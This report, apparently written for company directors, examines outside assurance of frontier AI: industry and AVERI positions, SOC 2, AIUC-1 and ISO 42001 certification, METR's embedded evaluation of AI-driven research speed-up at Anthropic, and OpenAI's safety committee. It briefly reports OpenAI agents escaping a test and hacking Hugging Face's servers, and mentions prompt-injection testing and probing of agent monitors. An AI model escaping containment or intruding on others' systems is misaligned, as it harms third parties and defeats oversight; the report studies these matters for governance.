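The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier AI, says in its August 2025 report that outside assessments can complement, but not replace, a company's internal safety work and governance. AVERI takes the same position in its paper.

The main disagreement is over who decides what outsiders examine. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, based on whether the developers expect to learn something useful. Assessors may confirm the company's results by repeating tests or checking its reasoning, use their own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. A biologist who designs a test for the company's own use is providing expertise, which is valuable but is not assurance.

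The Forum would also give assessors only the information they need and protect training data and model weights, both of which an AAL-3 auditor would expect to examine. This caution is reasonable because each additional person with access to a model's weights could leak them. Secure rooms, background checks and splitting sensitive material among several auditors would reduce this risk but not remove it. A company that followed the Forum's approach strictly could probably support a good AAL-1 audit and parts of an AAL-2 audit, but it could not show a determined sceptic that it had no undisclosed models.

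The Forum is more cautious about what assessors can achieve, and some of its caution is justified. It points out that qualified people are scarce, that the same model can answer the same question differently twice, and that a review of documents shows how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it performs under attack. These are good reasons to state an audit's limits clearly, but weaker reasons to let the company set them.

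### Can auditors keep up?

Taylor argues that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to check it. Part of the problem is the quantity of evidence. When METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR used AI to analyse them and spent roughly $400,000 on computing. That is close to the paper's estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

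Auditors probably can't avoid using AI to read the transcripts, but they then have to trust another system. If that system shares weaknesses with the model that wrote the transcripts, it may miss that model's mistakes. To test it, an auditor can plant known problems in the transcripts and count how many it finds. A result of 45 out of 50 gives a rough estimate of how often it misses problems, at least the kinds people already know to look for.

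Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. The paper includes interviews even at AAL-1, and its higher levels depend on them more heavily. An engineer can tell an auditor in ten minutes which test nobody trusts, which the auditor might never learn from the files.

AVERI would address the problem of speed by keeping the aims of an audit stable and letting the methods change. This is more convincing for some questions than for others. Auditors can already use records and interviews to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release and whether staff used a model before its tests were complete. These questions do not become harder to answer each time a model improves. Methods for judging whether a model would do something rare and terrible are much less developed.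 An auditor who can answer only the first kind of question should say so, but those answers would still be useful.

There may not be enough auditors to ask even the easier questions. In January the paper estimated that dedicated evaluation organisations had only a few hundred people working on frontier AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and AI companies can hire them away. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved.

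In an interview with Kahn, Brundage proposed addressing the shortage with teams drawn from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities, so that nobody needs every skill. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, told Irwin in November that the shortage could probably be overcome, but that it would take a concerted effort. The paper also suggests training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the income. Demand for audits could come from insurers, large customers and investors, but according to the paper, they would probably not reach every developer. For example, a company that keeps its models for its own use has no customers to ask for an audit.

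## AI assurance by accounting and certification firms

Large customers often want outside evidence about an AI product before they buy it, and accounting and certification firms already sell several kinds. According to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*, Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing services to verify AI systems, which could bring them significant new revenue. In *AI Accuracy*, the American accounting firm Sensiba promises its clients shorter sales cycles and lower legal liability. Directors can learn something from these examinations, but companies mostly buy them to satisfy customers, and the most common ones cover a company's procedures rather than what its model does.

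### Subject matter and criteria

In most countries an accountant would examine an AI system under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard. Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, calls it "the natural home for AI assurance".

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds, and claims that the agent gives correct refund information 97% of the time. The agent's behaviour is the subject matter, and the 97% is the retailer's measurement of it. The criteria specify which questions count, what makes an answer correct, and which version of the agent to measure.

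Under ISAE 3000, an accountant may accept an assurance engagement only if the criteria for judging the system are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and if the report's readers can see them. The criteria are not neutral if managers picked the 500 easiest test questions, and they are incomplete if a third of customers write in Spanish but all the test questions are in English. Criteria are reliable if two competent assessors using them would reach much the same result, so no accountant should give assurance that an agent is "trustworthy" without a far more precise definition.

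For reasonable assurance on the 97% figure, the accountant might regrade a sample of the answers and confirm which version produced them. For limited assurance, interviewing the testers and looking for odd patterns in the scores might be enough.

Some accountants report test results without giving a conclusion or opinion. Sensiba, for example, sells its AI testing as an agreed-upon procedures (AUP) engagement, in which the accountant carries out tests that the client has agreed to and reports the results. A finding that 460 of 500 answers were correct may be useful, but readers must decide whether the questions were the right ones.

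### SOC 2 reports

American software companies more often buy a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, writes the criteria, and only licensed accountants can carry out the examination. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the five areas a report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is mandatory, and the company chooses which of the others to add.

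Managers first describe the system and assert that its controls meet the criteria. The accountant then gives an opinion on the description and the controls. In a Type 1 report, the opinion covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, it also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

Suppose the retailer requires a manager to approve every change to the agent's written instructions. A Type 1 report dated 30 June would show only that this rule existed and made sense on that day. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might test 25 of the 140 changes made since January and find two that no manager had approved. The report would list both exceptions, but the accountant could still give a clean opinion if another control made up for them, and a director who read only that opinion would not learn about the exceptions.

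The managers' description also limits what the accountant examines. If the retailer rents its model from an AI developer, it can leave the developer's controls out of the report, provided it discloses this. Customers usually receive the report under a confidentiality agreement. No SOC 2 rule requires the retailer to send the report to its board.

The AICPA wrote the current SOC 2 criteria before companies used AI agents widely, and an AI company can still get a clean SOC 2 report without anyone testing whether its model can be manipulated. According to Umesh, the AICPA proposed a revision in October 2026 with new "points of focus" on subjects including model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned training data and automated decisions. Points of focus are suggestions rather than separate requirements. If the AICPA approves them, they will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December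 2027, but companies may adopt them earlier. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports a second consultation on how managers should describe their systems.

### AIUC-1 and the joint offering

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched a certification called AIUC-1 in 2025. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, METR, the Center for AI Safety and McKinsey. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was an early investor.

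AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps close them. It then attacks the working agent with hostile prompts and checks for invented answers, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. An outside auditor then examines the evidence. Schellman was the first firm AIUC accredited for this work. It earns money from these audits, as do the certification firm BSI and now Sensiba (2026). AIUC issues the certificate and retests the agent every quarter.

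In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer AIUC-1 together with a SOC 2 examination. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is still in pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, expects the full launch in early 2027. The accountant examines the company's controls, while under AIUC-1's existing arrangements AIUC tests the agent. The customer sees a SOC 2 report and a certificate. A board should also ask for the latest quarterly results, which Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to request because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

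One recent certificate gives an idea of how much testing is involved. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its own AI agents had passed AIUC-1 after more than 900 technical tests. KPMG reported no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. If all 900 tests had measured the same kind of failure and found none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about

3 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.33%.

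But the tests covered several dangers, including invented answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. If 150 of the tests were for prompt injection, the bound for that danger alone would be 2%. A few weeks of tests like these would at best reach the lowest AI Assurance Level.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, is more worried about incentives. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, and AIUC-1 does not define "agent". AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also tests safeguards that it has just helped the client improve, which is self-review.

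AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified dangerous agents. This is a better answer than most assessors can give, because a lenient tester usually pays nothing when a client's product fails. Insurance claims would also give AIUC a record of real failures, which AI assessors need. But an insurer loses money only on harm that its policies cover, and it collects fees and premiums long before it learns whether its tests were good enough.

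### Certifying the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines companies use to govern their AI. A company must assess the risks of its AI and its possible effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors first review the documents and the system's design, then check how it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

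An ISO 42001 certificate is weak evidence about how a model behaves because the standard contains no pass mark for models, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. One retailer might accept an agent that gives wrong refund information in 5% of chats, and another might insist on 0.1%. Both could qualify if they defined their tests, ran them and acted on the results as planned. The auditor checks the company's testing process but does not usually test the model. The certificate Anthropic announced in January 2025 was reasonable evidence of an organised approach to AI risk, but it could not show whether the company's models would resist a skilled attacker.

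The rules for certifiers are more developed than those for AI testers. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. The additions are meant to help these firms audit AI management systems competently and consistently. The general standard bars certifiers from selling clients advice on building the systems they certify. AIUC's help with closing gaps would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

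National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page, cites accreditation from three of them for its ISO 42001 work. BSI also audits companies' procedures for AIUC-1, but AIUC accredits it for that work. In both schemes, the company being audited chooses and pays the certifier.

### One agent, three examinations

Suppose the retailer's agent can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200. The retailer has a Type 2 SOC 2 report on security, an ISO 42001 certificate and the results of 900 technical tests. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells a customer-service agent, lists data leaks, invented answers and unsafe use of tools among the common risks. The table also includes failures that have more to do with the company than with the agent.

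| Failure | SOC 2 report | ISO 42001 certificate | Technical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee can still read customers' chats | Likely to catch it by sampling staff who left | Could miss it if the auditor checks only the procedure | Misses it; testers only send messages to the agent |
| A customer tricks the agent into an improper refund | Could miss it, because the agent had permission to issue refunds | Could miss it if the company had assessed the risk | Likely to catch familiar tricks |
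| The agent invents a returns policy | Could miss it; accuracy is outside a report on security | Could miss it | Likely to catch it if the questions cover returns |
| Managers let the agent chase unpaid bills without considering who might be harmed | Could miss it | Likely to catch it at the next audit | Misses it unless testers know about the new use |
| The supplier changes the model a week later | Could miss it if the supplier is outside the report | Could miss it until the next audit | Misses it until the next test |

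A rare failure could get past all three. Suppose the agent reveals another customer's address in one chat in 2,000. The SOC 2 auditor could find every access control in order, since the agent is allowed to read addresses, and the ISO auditor could find a sensible privacy process. If the 900 tests resemble ordinary chats, the chance that none of them exposes the leak is

(1 − 1/2,000)^900 ≈ 0.64.

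With 40,000 chats a month, the agent would give away about 20 addresses monthly until the leak was found. Three quarterly retests, each with 900 new questions, would cut the chance of missing the leak to about 17%. Repeating the original 900 questions would help much less. Customers would probably complain before the third retest, so a director might also ask who reads the complaints.

### Independence rules and technical skill

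Accountants have a good case for taking part in AI assurance. They have detailed independence rules, licences they can lose, and long practice in checking evidence. An accountant who cannot judge a prompt-injection test can still find out who ran it, on which version, and whether the reported results match the logs. These checks would expose a false report, but they would not detect a weak test reported honestly.

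The profession's quality review is weaker for SOC 2 than for company accounts. The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 work. Accounting firms instead review one another under an AICPA programme, much as the large audit firms did when Deloitte passed Arthur Andersen. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has issued guidance to help these reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 examinations. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) claims that the market is repeating the mistakes that destroyed Andersen. RISCPoint sells compliance services and gains from doubts about its competitors, but Zeltser also thinks that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

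Large accounting firms have another conflict because they also sell advice on AI. KPMG (2026) advertises services ranging from designing and implementing AI to giving independent assurance on it, and notes that it may not be allowed to provide some of them to its audit clients.

Accountants largely accept that AI assurance requires skills they lack. *The trust problem with AI*, from British Columbia's accounting body, CPABC, calls it naïve to think that accountants will do this work alone and predicts that their teams will include AI engineers and scientists. Legara notes that auditors' knowledge of machine learning is uneven. PwC UK (2025) launched formal assurance on AI controls but described it as separate from its advisory services, which include testing and validating AI tools. A client that pays PwC to test a model could therefore receive advice rather than an assurance opinion.

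ISAE 3000 lets accountants use outside experts, but the accountants must assess each expert's competence and objectivity, and they remain solely responsible for the conclusion. This works well with property valuers, whose methods accountants have seen for decades. An accountant may be unable to tell whether an AI tester's attack on a model was thorough or lazy. An accounting firm would need at least one senior person who can tell the difference and has enough authority to refuse to sign.

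AI evaluators could also work under the accountants' standard, which is open to assessors from other professions if they follow independence and quality rules at least as demanding as those accountants follow. A testing organisation that did so would probably have to stop advising the companies it assessed, and would still need someone outside the organisation to inspect its work.

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells both kinds of examination, argues that AI assurance needs technical evaluators for the model and assurance professionals for governance and controls. That division is sensible, but before relying on a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate together, directors should check that both cover the same agent, version and period. If the accountant examined the controls around version 4 and AIUC tested version 5, the board has only one kind of evidence for each version.

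## METR's assessors inside Anthropic

Accounting and certification firms usually examine an AI system from outside, over a few weeks. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. The best-documented case is at Anthropic, where people from METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also has no publicly known right to report to Anthropic's directors.

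### Who sees what

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR staff have company computers and desks and can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It does not pay METR, though it gives METR free use of its models.

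Anthropic's explanation is similar to the usual argument for having an auditor. Some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious people or competitors, so it cannot publish everything, but outsiders who have seen the information can tell the public what they concluded and why. For this to work, readers must trust the evaluators, and the evaluators must be able to publish enough of their reasoning for others to question it.

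Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack models with hostile prompts, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. That September announcement described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but by October only METR had that level of access. A director who hears that "independent evaluators" have examined a model therefore has reason to ask which ones.

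METR's terms had improved quickly. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they had agreed to do under older terms. They had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

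### Twice the old pace

When AI speeds up AI research, people have less time to find a danger in one model before the next arrives. If the pace of progress doubles, a safety review every six months covers as much change as a yearly review did before.

METR studied the pace of model improvement at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took roughly 27 person-weeks, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. An ordinary customer could have seen almost none of this information.

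The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on a single scale. METR divided the rate at which Anthropic's models had improved on this scale since October 2025 by their earlier rate. For example, an increase from 10 points a year to 19 would give a ratio of 1.9.

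| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores including other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when the analysis includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the finding more.

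The overall judgement also covers only well-specified tasks, where a test can check the answer. Research includes many tasks that are harder to score, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. A model could become twice as good at writing code without its research judgement improving as quickly.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. In the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for

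0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8

of the increase, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2. If the true pace were only 1.3, AI's contribution would be 0.24. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers have drawn stronger conclusions than these numbers alone can support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as showing no observed bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. The article says that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. That may be right, but the extrapolation relies on about one year of data, and METR could not estimate the trend's slope precisely.

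### A number just below two

METR also checked what Anthropic had said about the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, acknowledged a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

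METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's wording, "less than two". Anthropic's wording was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty that made the number worrying. An outside tester with access only to the public report could not have noticed the omission.

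In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A director would want to know both judgments, because the first might support continuing the work and the second might mean that the company should already have begun preparing for greater danger.

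This review resembles an auditor's attestation engagement more than the larger assessment does, because METR checked a claim that Anthropic had made. In the larger assessment, METR did its own measuring, as in a direct engagement. Neither used the accountants' standard, so METR's conclusions carry no formal level of assurance.

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions. It also cited its own earlier research, which had found that people's estimates in such surveys are poorly calibrated. The later assessment used much better evidence, from interviews and several kinds of internal data.

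### The missing evidence

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they often did. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

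The company said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard even to describe without revealing them. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

That reliance is considerable because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. Brinsa reports that most but not all of the METR staff on the project judged a doubling likely. Outside researchers who saw the evidence might have sided with the minority.

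METR's earlier work had rarely left readers in this position. In February and March 2026, it studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted, the redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The difference probably stems more from the subject than from the contract. Details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research are among its most valuable secrets, and deeper access gives evaluators more evidence that they cannot publish.

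Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had anticipated part of the problem six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the science was not yet developed enough to justify talk of "auditing" AI companies. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled methods for testing such claims. An expert's conclusion based on secret evidence can be useful in a mature field, where others know how such experts usually reach their conclusions, but in a new field outsiders need the evidence to find out whether the method works.

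On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

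Anthropic has a respectable reason for the redactions. If its methods do double the speed of AI research, publishing them could help every other developer go faster, when Anthropic is asking the industry to slow down. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and White describes the information as highly commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions prevented a dangerous race and how many only protected Anthropic's business.

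A second team could read the redacted evidence and report only whether it agreed with METR. METR's whole assessment took about half a person-year, so even repeating it in full would cost little for a company of Anthropic's size, though more people would see the secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR says in its *Updates* that it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

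### The directors and the Trust

No publicly known term gives METR the right to report to Anthropic's board or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023 to keep its leaders attentive to the public interest. METR staff may have spoken to directors or trustees, but informal conversations don't give METR a reporting right that executives cannot withdraw.

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect some of its directors and can remove the ones they elect. Under the original plan, they would eventually elect a majority of the board. Their independence is limited because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

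Anthropic's safety framework has given the board and the Trust information from outsiders, but through executives. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, then shared the decision and any external feedback with both bodies before going ahead. This is better than telling directors nothing, but it relies on the people who made the decision to pass on criticism of it.

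Suppose METR found that research at Anthropic was running three times as fast as before, and that the company's safety tests could no longer keep up. The directors could delay a release, move engineers from research to testing, or hire another assessor to check the finding. As a last resort, they could replace the chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside the shareholders' financial interest, so they would have legal room to accept an expensive delay.

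The trustees could do less than the board, and more slowly. They could press the directors they had elected and replace them if they refused to act, but they could not order a pause. A finding that needed a decision within days would therefore have to go to the board. The Trust would be the better recipient for a report that the board had repeatedly ignored serious findings.

METR can publish its conclusions, which lets it get around any executive who wants to hide a result. Publication can also bring outside pressure, as Byrne's letter did three weeks after the November report. But it works worst when the decisive evidence is a trade secret, and those findings most need a private route to the board. The public version will be vague, and a director who reads only that will know little more than a journalist does.

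Anthropic's reason for the redactions does not apply to its own directors, who must protect its secrets and oversee the research. Directors of Delaware companies can also inspect company records for purposes related to their role, so they could ask for the unredacted report, but they would first have to know that it contained something worth asking about. Anthropic could avoid this by sending them METR's full report when its executives receive it, then letting them meet METR without any executives present. It could do the same for the trustees under a confidentiality agreement.

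Such a meeting would also create a record. In the first Boeing case, shareholders had to use emails and minutes to piece together what directors had known. A written report from METR would make it harder for directors to say later that nobody had told them of its findings, although it would not oblige them to agree with it.

### The evaluators' own conditions

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter published on 18 September. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Miles Brundage of AVERI. Several run testing organisations that would gain work if companies followed the advice, and one works at METR. They signed in a personal capacity.

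The letter asks companies to allow evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with their boards and other privileged oversight bodies. At Anthropic, those other bodies would naturally include the Trust. "Unfiltered" matters more than "prompt" because an executive could forward a report promptly but attach a note explaining away its main finding.

| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
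|---|---|---|
| No other significant business with the company, and no pay that depends on findings | No payment; free use of models | Anthropic pays it, and the two have other business |
| Access like that of senior staff doing similar assessments | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Less than METR |
| Unfiltered communication with the board | No publicly known right | No publicly known right |
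| Publication, with redactions only for a few critical interests | No veto, but heavy redaction in November | More limited rights than METR |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Funding comes from elsewhere; access depends on Anthropic | Fees come from Anthropic |

The letter permits redactions that protect critical intellectual property interests, so Anthropic could argue that its November redactions complied. The letter also calls for a time limit on the redaction process, and METR published only a week after its work at the company ended. But in that assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the letter's list. A right that broad lets a company decide for itself whether to redact sparingly.

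Another condition is that companies bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Anthropic has begun to do this with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. But if only one of them can see the most sensitive evidence, the other two cannot usefully dispute its conclusions about that evidence.

The signatories want evaluators and companies to turn conditions like these into enforced standards, and they give AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, as an example. According to the Forum, early adopters include SecureBio and METR, which used it for the spring study of four companies. Adoption is voluntary. An evaluator that breaches AEF-1 may lose its reputation, but evaluators are not licensed, and no inspector checks their work as the PCAOB checks auditors' work.

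### Friends, donors and clients

Some critics think METR's position is too weak for these terms to matter much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No" and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

The first charge rests partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

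METR's staff have said that an Anthropic risk report did not support its conclusion, and that the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. In March 2026, one of them spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This record is some evidence that friendship with Anthropic staff does not soften METR's findings, but the friendship remains, so METR's independence in appearance is still open to doubt. METR could keep staff with the closest ties off Anthropic work and tell readers that it had done so.

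Staffing is also a fair concern, because six people cannot follow everything at a large AI company. Even the OCC's roughly 65 examiners at JPMorgan did not prevent the London Whale trading losses. A small team can do useful work if it chooses narrow questions, as METR did in November, but it cannot support a claim that nothing dangerous is happening elsewhere in the company.

Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The October terms, published a month after Gyges wrote, removed Anthropic's veto over METR's reports but gave METR no power over the company's decisions. METR has previously said that it did not mean to claim it was auditing anyone, so some of the disappointment comes from how other people have described its role.

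METR's funding poses fewer conflicts of interest than that of most assessors. METR says on its website that it relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The British government's AI Security Institute has also given money, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, enough for it to survive the loss of any one donor.

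METR's published rule covers AI companies' employees but does not mention their investors. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. There is no sign that either has tried to influence METR, and both have given to many organisations. But METR's policy is to disclose conflicts it cannot remove, and a short statement on donors' stakes in the companies it assesses would fit that policy.

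The need for access may put more pressure on METR than the need for money. METR's donors pay for research that only a developer can make possible, so METR could be well funded and still lose much of its purpose if Anthropic ended the arrangement. A fixed term, with dismissal only by independent directors for stated reasons, would reduce that pressure.

Accenture has the more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, and said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In December 2025, the two companies had also formed a joint business group to sell services built on Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

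In Accenture's favour, it is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture also knows how businesses use AI, which a small research nonprofit may not.

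The same argument would have made Arthur Andersen look safe, since Enron was only one of its many clients. The incentives that matter at Accenture are those of the evaluators at Faculty and the executives who set their pay. If those executives also have sales targets for Claude services, the evaluators face much the same pressure as a safety engineer whose boss wants to launch.

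## OpenAI's board committee and outside assessors

A right to report to directors is more useful if some of them are responsible for safety and can act on the reports. An OpenAI board committee has had that job since 2024. But there is no public evidence that staff warnings reached it before July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

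### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the directors' failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The first members were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

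Altman and Taylor left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

Under its published terms, OpenAI gives the committee, "along with the full board", the power to delay a release, so it is unclear what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the other directors did not. The company's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations, so its members need another way to learn about anything the leaders leave out.

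In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed this, according to Fortune (2025). Those agreements are harder to abandon than a board resolution, which directors can reverse whenever they like. The committee stayed with the nonprofit. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but he may observe its meetings and see the safety information it receives. The Foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so its directors have some financial reason to want successful launches.

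Kolter told the Associated Press at the time that the committee could ask to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever stopped one, because its proceedings are confidential.

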